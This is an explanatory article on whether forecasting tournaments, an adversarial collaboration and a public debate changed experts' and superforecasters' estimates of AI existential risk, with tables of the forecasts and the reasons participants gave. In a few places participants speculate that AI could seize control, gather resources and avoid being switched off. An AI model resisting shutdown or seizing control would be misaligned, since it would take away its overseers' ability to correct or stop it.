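# Do adversarial collaborations and public debates change forecasts about AI?

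## What counts as a change of mind about AI risk?

People often confuse two kinds of forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). One kind, called a timeline, estimates when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The other estimates how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, usually by a fixed date such as 2100. Researchers and professional forecasters disagree about both, and sometimes their dates differ by centuries and their probabilities by a factor of more than a hundred. Since 2022, several projects have brought the disagreeing sides together in a forecasting tournament, a joint study, recorded debates, long written exchanges and bets. Whether any of these changed minds depends partly on what counts as a change of mind.

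AI that comes sooner leaves less time to prepare, but people can agree about the timeline and still disagree about the danger. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make and test forecasts, had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk work together for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the less worried side gave a 90% chance, and the more worried side an 88% chance, that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (human extinction, or a collapse of population or world output lasting at least a million years) differed by more than a factor of a hundred.

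Forecasters call any change in a stated probability or date an *update*, whichever forecast changed. Someone can bring their timeline forward by ten years without changing their estimate of the risk, or keep the same timeline but lower their risk estimate because governments have begun to act.

The study's organizers called the two sides "concerned" and "skeptic". The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well, and the organizers expected all of them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. The skeptics had each put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in a tournament the year before. The labels are a little unfair to the skeptics, since many of them described themselves as worried, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

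"Forecaster" is a more ambiguous word, because it refers to different sides in different arguments. Nine of the eleven skeptics were *superforecasters*, meaning generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on world events that resolve within about two years. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2022 tournament, too, the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. So in the institute's studies "the forecasters" are mostly the people who doubt that catastrophe is near. But in arguments over timelines, the people who call their work forecasting are often the ones who expect the fastest change, such as the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Even in the 2023 study the division wasn't clean, since several of the concerned participants had strong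 public records on short-run questions.

Superforecasters usually begin from a *base rate*, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. Comparable cases are fairly easy to list for an election or a border war but not for human extinction by AI, where the starting estimate depends largely on which cases the forecaster chooses. Someone who counts how rarely the whole world changes quickly will start with a very low probability, while someone who counts the large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents will start much higher.

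### Adversarial collaboration and public debate

The 2023 study used *adversarial collaboration*, a method from psychology in which people who disagree settle on a method together, state each other's views fairly, and say in advance what evidence would move them. The idea owes most to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In *Experiences of Collaborative Research* (2003), he looked back on decades of published attacks and replies and concluded that controversy was wasted effort. He hoped journal editors would one day require critics and their targets to explore their differences together first.

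*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes an adversarial collaboration about a famous reasoning error. After reading a sketch of Linda, an outspoken woman who cares about social justice, most people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig thought the error would vanish if researchers asked for counts ("of 100 people like Linda, how many are...") and worded the question so that nobody could read "and" as "or". Kahneman predicted that it would survive one of Hertwig's new wordings. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data.

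In their first experiment, students made the error, as Kahneman had expected. They guessed that about 25 people in 100 were bank tellers but that 40 were feminist bank tellers. Hertwig suspected that an unrelated filler question had distorted the answers. Without it, the estimates under his wording were almost equal, at 21 and 22. Kahneman then proposed a version with five fillers and a ranking task, and the error returned, with estimates of 14 bank tellers and 23 feminist bank tellers. Each man could produce the result he expected under conditions he had chosen. They still disagreed at the end of the project, but wrote that they preferred to judge its success by surprising results and new testable hypotheses rather than by agreement.

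Under the protocol that Kahneman and his co-authors published, each side names results that would change its mind "at least to some extent" and says beforehand how it would interpret results it did not want. The arbiter records these answers. Kahneman insisted on the record partly because of his own experience. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he recalled designing test after test with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, to settle a disagreement about attention. Each would accept a test as fair, but when the result went against them, they would think of a clever reason within minutes why it had never threatened their theory. He called this sudden cleverness the "15 IQ point benefit".

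Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has long studied forecasting and who co-wrote the 2023 study, took up the method with the psychologist Cory Clark. Their Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania asks scholars to describe each other's positions in terms the other side accepts, design a test that both think could change their minds, and publish the results jointly, whichever side the results favor. Clark, Tetlock and two colleagues argued in *Keep your enemies close* (2022) that without such rules, scholars pick definitions that protect their favored theories and don't address their opponents' best arguments. Nobody can run an experiment on the year 2100, so the participants in the 2023 study looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and that ought to shift their long-run forecasts of AI risk.

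Speakers in a public debate are instead trying to persuade the audience, so they gain little by putting the opponent's case well and clearly hurt their chances by conceding a point. Kahneman complained, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Inside the Psychologist's Studio*, that observers of academic quarrels "keep points like a boxing match". When organizers measure anything, they tend to poll the audience. A debate can therefore change the audience's views without changing either speaker's.

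In an exchange with Clark and Chris Ferguson in *Adversarial Collaborations*, the psychologist Lee Jussim defended open argument and flatly rejected Kahneman's view that controversy is wasted. He argued that some published claims are wrong by definition or by logic, that no new experiment will fix them, and that somebody has to say so. Ferguson doubted that scholars who have spent years trying to destroy each other would agree to collaborate at all. In his experience, the method works best among people who like each other and would not mind being wrong. If that is right, volunteers for adversarial collaborations are easier to persuade than the average partisan, and we should expect other people to change their minds less.

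Even among people who volunteer for adversarial collaborations, the evidence of changed minds is modest. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave answers too unclear to classify. Nobody thought the results had favored the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponents had not moved enough. The survey relied on participants' memories, with no record of what they believed at the start, and included only people whose projects reached or neared publication.

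A more encouraging case is *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, from June 2026, in which Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe two camps who disagreed about when people overestimate the number of minority faces in a display. The camps ran two experiments together, and their confidence in the main hypotheses drew closer once they saw the results. But by then they had data on the question in dispute, and people arguing about 2100 have no such data.

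### Showing that argument did the moving

To show that argument changed a forecast, a study needs at least the same people's answers to the same question before and after the argument, and each person's own explanation of why their number changed. It also has to rule out the effect of news, because there is a lot of AI news and people who argue for two months will also read it during that time. One way is to take the two measurements very close together. A better way is to include a comparison group that forecasts on the same days but takes no part in the argument.

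At an evening event at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI threatens extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched 89 people's answers to the same anonymous survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among 15 people who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

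No news story is likely to have reached the hall between the two surveys, so news probably does not explain the change. The design is weaker at ruling out other explanations. The survey did not ask people why they had moved. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some may have felt pressure to give the answer that seemed expected, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. There was no comparison group, and the speaker is a co-author of the paper. The event probably raised the numbers, but the survey cannot show whether the arguments caused the rise or whether it lasted beyond that week.

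The 2023 collaboration collected participants' reasons as well as their forecasts, but it ran for two months just after the release of GPT-4, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the policy response to AI.

Forecasters' stated reasons for changing their minds also deserve some suspicion. Kahneman thought that people mostly believe their reasons because they already believe the conclusion. He cited experiments by the psychologist Lee Ross, who had people guess which of several suicide notes were genuine and gave them false scores. Those with high scores came to believe they were unusually empathetic, and still believed it after learning that the scores were wrong. A forecaster who says "the argument about regulation moved me" gives some evidence of why the forecast changed, but may be sincerely mistaken.

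The wording of the question matters as much as the timing. Respondents to the Harvard survey were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answered nearly the same question without that assumption, and their median answer was 5%, compared with 50% at Harvard before the talk. The surveys also polled different people in different years, so the gap between their results doesn't measure a change of mind.

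### Percentage points and log-odds

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and another at 0.1%. Both then see evidence that they agree is four times as likely if the world is headed for catastrophe as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, each should multiply their *odds* by four, where the odds are the probability that the catastrophe happens divided by the probability that it does not. The worried forecaster moves from odds of 1 to 4 to even odds, and the skeptical one from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 250.

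| Invented forecaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 20% | 50% | +30 | +1.39 |
| Skeptical | 0.1% | 0.4% | +0.3 | +1.39 |

The last column uses the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Multiplying the odds by four always adds 1.39 on this scale, so the two people moved by the same amount. In percentage points, one moved a hundred times as far as the other, and the gap between them grew from about 20 points to about 50, even though they accepted the same evidence and gave it the same weight.

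The right scale depends on the question. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster should look at percentage points, because expected harm rises in proportion to the probability. Someone asking whether an argument persuaded a skeptic should look at log-odds, because a person who starts at 0.1% can double or triple the estimate and move only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. But log-odds can make changes in very small forecasts look more important than they are. The lowest forecast on the skeptic side in 2023 rose from 0.0000001% at the start to 0.0001% at the end, which is a thousandfold increase and a very large change in log-odds, but too small in percentage points to affect a budget.

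Some changes of mind do not show up on either scale. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that is known to have a star on one face and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, and a single figure does not show how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance about the die. A forecaster might learn a lot, become surer of the range, and still report the same number. At Harvard, average confidence rose, including among the 61% of matched respondents whose probability did not change.

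### Agreement and accuracy

*Convergence* is a narrowing of the gap between two sides' forecasts, whichever side moves. It is sometimes progress, but two people can also converge on a wrong number. Ezra Karger, one of the economists behind the institute's studies, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the experts and the accurate forecasters in his own studies might both be mistaken. In all three of Kahneman's experimental collaborations, both sides made predictions that failed. He thought this was useful because the collaborations tested each theory in ways its proponent would never have chosen.

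Convergence can make one group's forecast less accurate. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. If the two groups had compromised on 2032 or 2033, they would have converged completely, but the experts' forecast would have moved two or three years further from the truth.

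## Did the 2022 forecasting tournament bring experts and superforecasters closer?

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of disaster from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes, and spent months trying to change each other's minds. The two groups ended somewhat closer together on AI, almost entirely because the experts became less worried. The typical AI expert still thought extinction by AI about eight times as likely as the typical superforecaster did. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) that few people had changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

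Before the tournament, people who wanted a number for these risks often used the personal estimates that Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had published in *The Precipice*. Karger told 80,000 Hours that he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of a large group's views. They also found that writers used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to human extinction, so the team spent about six months writing definitions. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left. Neither matches the "existential catastrophe" of the 2023 study, so the two sets of forecasts are not directly comparable.

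### Stages and payments

In their call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), the organizers asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. The experts came from several fields, and only about 30 specialized in AI. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, said they had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common.

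Participants first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organizers merged these into mixed teams, where most of the debate between the two groups took place. Finally, each team read what the other teams had written and could revise once more. Everyone had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, and explain their answers. The explanations and discussion came to more than five million words.

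It is hard to pay people for accurate forecasts when a question won't resolve until 2100, or when nobody would be alive to be paid for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For questions that would resolve by 2030, the organizers used a standard scoring rule. For later dates they used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and earned more the closer they got. There is some evidence that people who do this well also forecast the near future more accurately, but nobody knows whether that holds for forecasts to 2100.

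The organizers awarded separate cash prizes for persuasion to participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. These incentives may not have been very strong. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that he gave little attention to the rewards for influencing others. He also worried that reciprocal scoring encouraged groupthink, because it gave people a reason to ignore evidence they would find hard to put into words.

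### The final forecasts

Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reported these final medians for AI:

| Event caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

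The experts thought extinction by 2030 was 200 times as likely as the superforecasters did, but extinction by 2100 only about eight times as likely. So some of the disagreement was about how soon the danger would arrive.

The groups also differed most, in percentage points, on AI. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 (4%) nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction. Their median for extinction by nuclear war was 0.074%, compared with 0.55% among nuclear experts. That gap is less than half a percentage point, but as a ratio it is about as large as the gap over AI. Both groups put extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Asteroid impacts, unlike AI takeovers, have a base rate that forecasters can look up. Karger took the groups' agreement on natural causes as evidence that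 the experts weren't simply exaggerating every small probability.

Still, the disagreement extended beyond AI. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that some participants thought the world was more fragile than others did.

The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, and among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because the top fifth of AI experts was five people, and the superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom already knew each other.

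### How far each group moved

Karger gave 80,000 Hours the medians for AI extinction by 2100 from the first stage, when people forecast in private, and from the last:

| Group | First stage | Final stage | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% | −3 | −0.72 |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% | −0.12 | −0.28 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but in log-odds it narrowed by less than a fifth. Both groups lowered their forecasts, so the superforecasters ended further from where the experts had started. If the two groups had been learning equally from each other, the superforecasters should have raised their forecasts.

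It isn't clear that argument caused even the fall in the experts' median forecast. Karger thought persuasion might explain it, but so might news at the time about growing attention to AI safety. He also warned that the change is statistically significant by the usual test only if one treats the forecasts as independent, which they are not, because the forecasters had argued in teams for months. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the first median includes people who later left, some of the fall could come from their leaving rather than from anyone changing their mind.

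Some individuals did change their minds. Karger saw exchanges in which one person pointed out a forgotten fact and the other agreed and revised. McCluskey's largest surprise, which was unrelated to AI, came when someone noted that an alien invasion would count as a natural cause of extinction. The organizers confirmed this, and he raised his forecast for natural causes from 0.01% to 2%. Other exchanges were unproductive. Karger described one type in which an expert would cite Ord's estimates and a superforecaster would reply that these were one philosopher's opinion, not evidence.

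A survey of the general public gives some idea of how stable such numbers are. Several hundred people recruited online gave a median of 2% for AI extinction by 2100, which is between the two groups in the tournament. The researchers then showed them a list of rare events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median dropped to one in 30 million. Changing how the question was asked moved the public's answer by a factor of 600,000, while four months of discussion moved the experts' answer by a factor of two. Part of the drop came from people choosing the lowest number on the list, whatever it was. The researchers hadn't tested this on experts or superforecasters, who are more used to small probabilities and would probably change their answers less.

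### Agreement about the near future

Karger and his co-authors compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried. The two groups' median forecasts for the next few years hardly differed, which was the most puzzling result.

Even on longer timelines the differences were modest. The AI experts expected an advanced AI system, which the organizers defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the superforecasters expected it in 2060. For an AI that had written three *New York Times* bestsellers, the dates were 2038 and 2050. The two groups disagreed much more about what such systems would do to the world. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

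After the tournament, the organizers surveyed participants to test whether different timelines explained their disagreement over risk. They asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, had arrived by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. If the two groups had differed mainly over when AGI would arrive, the assumption should have brought their forecasts closer. The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' fell from about nine to six, but the gap in percentage points nearly tripled.

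The remaining arguments were about what happens after powerful AI exists. In the teams' written summaries, those who doubted extinction argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places, that humans would fight back, and that regulators would keep AI away from critical systems. Those who were worried replied that an AI might need to succeed only once, and that people would hand over control because it was so much more efficient. Karger expected the short-run results to be muddled because a benchmark score from 2024 does not settle these arguments. When the institute scored 38 questions for *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, though the superforecasters underestimated AI progress more.

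The experts did move a long way on one near-term question, probably in the wrong direction. McCluskey reports that forecasts of the cost of the largest AI training run converged more than those on most other AI questions, and that the AI experts cut theirs from $10 billion to $180 million. He had forecast $12 billion for 2030 and expected the low forecasts to turn out wrong.

In their 2025 paper, Karger and colleagues offered a psychological explanation for the lack of movement. They reasoned that people who were weighing evidence carefully should have learned something from four months of discussion, while people looking to confirm their existing beliefs would not, especially when no result would embarrass them in their lifetimes. As support, they reported that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how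 worried everyone else was.

The overestimate is evidence of bias, but the pattern of forecasts can be explained without bias. Someone who thinks AI progress is exponential, and that AI becomes dangerous only once it is very capable, should also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Karger similarly told 80,000 Hours that the start of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line.

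The disagreement about probabilities also affected priorities less than one might expect. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only once, in the final survey, when asked to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world that was not yet spending anything on these risks.

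### Objections from participants and readers

Several participants blamed the format. Damien Laird had often learned from conversations with people who disagreed with him, but doubted he had ever learned that way from a comment thread where replies come hours or days later. He kept wanting to set up calls. Another participant described losing motivation as the work piled up. One early forecast took about 90 minutes, feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and the dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. McCluskey thought discussion had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks, but the persuasion stages lasted almost three months and covered 59 questions. He would rather have spent the time on a few important ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

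McCluskey's other complaint was about expertise. He noticed nobody with a deep knowledge of machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants, and he suspected that many updates were "the blind leading the blind". Many superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as another round of the hype that had disappointed before. He could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed, and he admits that he was unprepared to make the case. The AI extinction question had 88 superforecasters, 27 AI experts and 44 experts from other fields, and McCluskey guessed that the superforecasters' majority put mild peer pressure on the experts. Forecasting closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

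The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that the participants had had a fair chance to be persuaded. In a passage that Rosenberg and colleagues quote, he wrote that many of them "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before", and that a couple of months of discussion among a dozen other questions was probably not enough to absorb them. An expert who commented on McCluskey's account gave this some support. He said he had persuaded quite a few people to raise their estimates by mentioning things they hadn't thought of and by clearing up misreadings of the questions. But the superforecasters' median fell as they heard the arguments, when it should have risen if unfamiliarity had been the main obstacle.

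These objections appeared after the institute published the tournament's results in July 2023. It had already run the 2023 collaboration by then, so it cannot have designed that study to answer them. The study is still relevant, and the first hypothesis in its report is similar: that the disagreement had lasted because participants were poorly chosen, engaged too little or did not understand each other. Rosenberg and colleagues had worked with a much smaller group, given it one main question, and added background reading, moderators and video calls, which makes the study a fairly direct test of Alexander's and Laird's objections. It is a weaker test of McCluskey's complaint about expertise, because the organizers chose the concerned side mainly for its knowledge of AI risk, which is not the same as knowing how to build the systems. The organizers did set out to investigate the puzzle about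 the near future: if both sides expected similar things by 2030, would the answer to any question resolving by then change their minds about 2100?

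## How far did forecasts move in the 2023 adversarial collaboration?

The forecasts moved very little. Over two months, the median skeptic's estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Most of that fall came from concerned participants who said they were responding to new political and public attention to AI, which they would probably have noticed without the project.

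The project ended on May 31, 2023. The organizers released the full report in March 2024 with a forum post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, which drew a long discussion. Tetlock's October 2025 CV lists a 2025 version in the journal *Risk Analysis*, titled *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

### Participants and activities

The organizers chose skeptics from the 2022 tournament, looking for low forecasts, well-reasoned explanations and a collaborative manner. To find concerned participants, they started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field.

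Some skeptics and concerned participants started with similar forecasts. The most worried skeptic started at 3%, one percentage point below the least worried member of the concerned group. Two skeptics started above 1%, perhaps partly because "existential catastrophe" covers more than extinction, and three concerned participants started at 10% or below.

As extra preparation, the organizers asked the skeptics to read *Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's essays on how AI could transform the world within decades, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Most of the skeptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with experts on AI risk from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency.

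Most of the discussion took place on an online forum built for the project, where participants explained their forecasts and answered each other. Moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when an exchange became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-hour video call with a member of the other group, for a total of only about four hours each. On each call, the two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls.

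In one thread in the report, a skeptic with the alias Blake asked why a practically immortal AI that wanted humans gone would hurry to kill everyone this century when it could sterilize people slowly. A moderator replied that it could have good reasons to hurry, because resources drift out of reach as the universe expands and humans might build a rival AI. Flint, another skeptic, answered that an AI worried about lost resources should leave Earth quickly, because nearly all of them are elsewhere. Blake doubted that a superintelligent being would behave "like some digital T-Rex obsessed with resource consumption". The moderator acknowledged supplying the concerned side's argument, which goes well beyond the job Kahneman gave his arbiters.

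The organizers asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour, up to the ten-hour limit. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most the organizers would pay for, and the median concerned participant worked 31, close to the minimum.

### The forecasts before and after

Rosenberg and colleagues report these forecasts of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100:

| Group | Measure | Start | End |
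|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | Median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics | Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptics | Range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | Median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned | Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned | Range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. Correcting that error produced the thousandfold rise in the lowest skeptical forecast, which was the largest change in log-odds in the study.

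Excluding the typo, 15 of the 22 participants changed their forecast, about twice the share of scholars who told Isch and colleagues that an adversarial collaboration had shifted beliefs. But some of these changes were tiny, and adjusting a forecast by 0.02 percentage points is easier than giving up part of a theory.

The skeptics' median forecast rose while their mean fell because the mean depends heavily on the highest forecasts. The two skeptics with the highest forecasts lowered them from 3% to 2% and from 1.5% to 1%, which outweighed all the increases among those with lower forecasts.

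The medians can also depend on one person, because the median in a group of eleven is the sixth-highest forecast. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, which is the change made by a single participant who held the middle forecast at both the start and the end. The skeptics' rise from 0.10% to 0.12% was also one person's change. If either participant had kept their original forecast, their group's median would not have moved.

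### Two measures of the same gap

How much the groups converged depends on the scale used to measure it. In percentage points, the gap between their median forecasts fell from 24.9 to 19.9, or by about 20%.

Measured in log-odds, the gap between the two groups' medians shrank by about 8%. At the start, the concerned median was 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and the skeptical median was 0.10%, or odds of 1 to 999, so the concerned group's odds were 333 times as high. At the end, the odds were 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832, so the concerned group's were 208 times as high. The gap in log-odds is the natural logarithm of these ratios, which fell from 5.81 to 5.34.

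| Gap between the groups | Start | End | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians, in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | 20% |
| Medians, in log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 | 8% |
| Means, in percentage points | 27.9 | 23.3 | 16% |
| Means, in log-odds | 4.29 | 4.21 | 2% |

Each group's share of the convergence between the medians also depends on the scale. In percentage points, the concerned group accounts for practically all of it (5 points, compared with 0.02 for the skeptics). In log-odds, the skeptics account for almost two fifths, because going from 0.10% to 0.12% raises the odds by a fifth.

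Log-odds are the better guide to persuasion, and on that scale the 2023 project narrowed the gap between its two groups by 0.47, or only 8%. In the 2022 tournament, the gap between experts and superforecasters had narrowed by about 0.44. The comparison is rough because the questions and people were different, but the 2023 project's calls, moderators and expert sessions don't seem to have produced much extra convergence. The direction was more encouraging, since the two medians moved toward each other, whereas both had fallen in the tournament.

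The skeptics' average change in log-odds depends heavily on one participant, whose forecast rose a hundredfold, from 0.000001% to 0.0001%. With the typo excluded, the average is a substantial rise if this participant is included and a fall if not. When people forecast in millionths of a percent, no summary of their changes is very reliable, and each person's reasons for moving are more informative.

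### Why participants changed their forecasts

Participants explained most of their changes in writing. These are the six on the concerned side:

| Start | End | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | AI might take over without causing extinction |
| 60% | 30% | Growing public and political awareness made coordination or a slowdown more likely |
| 25% | 20% | Relevant people were taking the risk more seriously than expected |
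| 22.9% | 17.5% | The record of *Homo sapiens* driving other human species extinct was less bleak than expected |
| 21% | 18% | Had not taken regulation into account before |
| 4% | 2.4% | None given |

These forecasts fell by a combined 55 percentage points. The three people who cited the policy response to AI account for 38 of those points, and one of them for 30. If those three had kept their original forecasts, the group's median would have stayed at 25%.

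The effects of argument and events can't be completely separated. The participant who went from 21% to 18% credited "thinking a bit more deeply about AI regulation". The skeptics had been stressing all along that society would respond to danger, so the project may have prompted the thought, even if the news made it convincing. The participant who halved a 60% forecast said the change in public mood was only part of the reason.

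The clearest case of discussion moving a concerned participant is the fall from 65% to 55%. This person said the forum and the short forecasting exercises made them take seriously the chance that AI would seize control but leave some humans alive, for example because it needed time to use up the Earth's resources. They moved some of their probability to this outcome, which the question did not count, and gave it a 10% chance. So their forecast moved toward the skeptics, but they had not become much more optimistic about keeping control of AI.

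The concerned participants also predicted poorly what would change their forecasts. They had often said that particular policies would make little difference, but several later lowered their forecasts because of the attention policymakers were giving to AI. Rosenberg and colleagues call this inconsistent. The participants could reply that a general change in political mood is better news than any single law, but the mismatch is still a reason to be careful with people's forecasts of their own future opinions.

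Discussion and study affected the skeptics too, but in both directions. The skeptic who began at 3% became more worried after a discussion of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Learning that another person rated the risk higher than expected added to the worry. The skeptic later lowered the forecast to 2%, because regulation seemed likely to restrict open-source work and slow the whole technology. This change came after the project had formally ended. Without it, the skeptics' mean would have risen slightly instead of falling.

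Another skeptic raised their forecast from 0.1% to 0.3% after rereading the definition of existential catastrophe and hearing warnings from AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton. While preparing for a call with the other side, they looked more closely at one part of the definition, which required the world economy to stay below $1 trillion a year for a million years. They worked out that this would mean the death of at least 85% of humanity, which made it seem less likely, and lowered their forecast to 0.2%.

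A third skeptic answered a series of questions by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that break the case for AI catastrophe into steps. The answers implied a risk about a hundredth of the skeptic's existing forecast of 0.2%. The skeptic halved the forecast, explaining that they had deliberately set it high to allow for how little anyone can know about the distant future.

The skeptic whose forecast rose the most, from 0.4% to 1.1%, had started to worry about the period when AIs have growing power over humans but are not yet clearly superior. The skeptic compared this period to the "Thucydides Trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace an established one.

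Two of the remaining changes happened without any new argument about AI. One skeptic doubled a very low forecast because most other people's were higher, citing "wisdom of the crowds". The skeptic whose forecast rose a hundredfold had asked on a call how likely it was that events in the next seven years would change their forecast. They put the chance at about 50% and thought any change would almost certainly be upward. They then realized that someone who expects to raise a forecast later should probably raise it now, and multiplied theirs by ten. Later they multiplied it by ten again, with "very little in the way of logic", after a long argument with themselves about the number of zeros.

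The skeptics reconsidered their forecasts more than their small net change suggests. Three moved first one way and then the other, though one reversed only after the project had formally ended. The skeptics were evidently willing to revise their numbers, but what they learned did not consistently favor the concerned side.

The reasons also help explain why the two scales gave such different results. The prospect of regulation lowered forecasts in both groups. When the same news makes everyone less worried, the gap in percentage points tends to shrink, because high forecasts can drop by more points than low ones. That can happen without either side accepting anything the other has said.

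### Whether the two sides understood each other

The groups may have moved so little because they were talking past each other. To test this, the organizers asked everyone at the end to name the three best arguments on each side. They then compared each group's arguments for its own side with the arguments the other group gave for that side.

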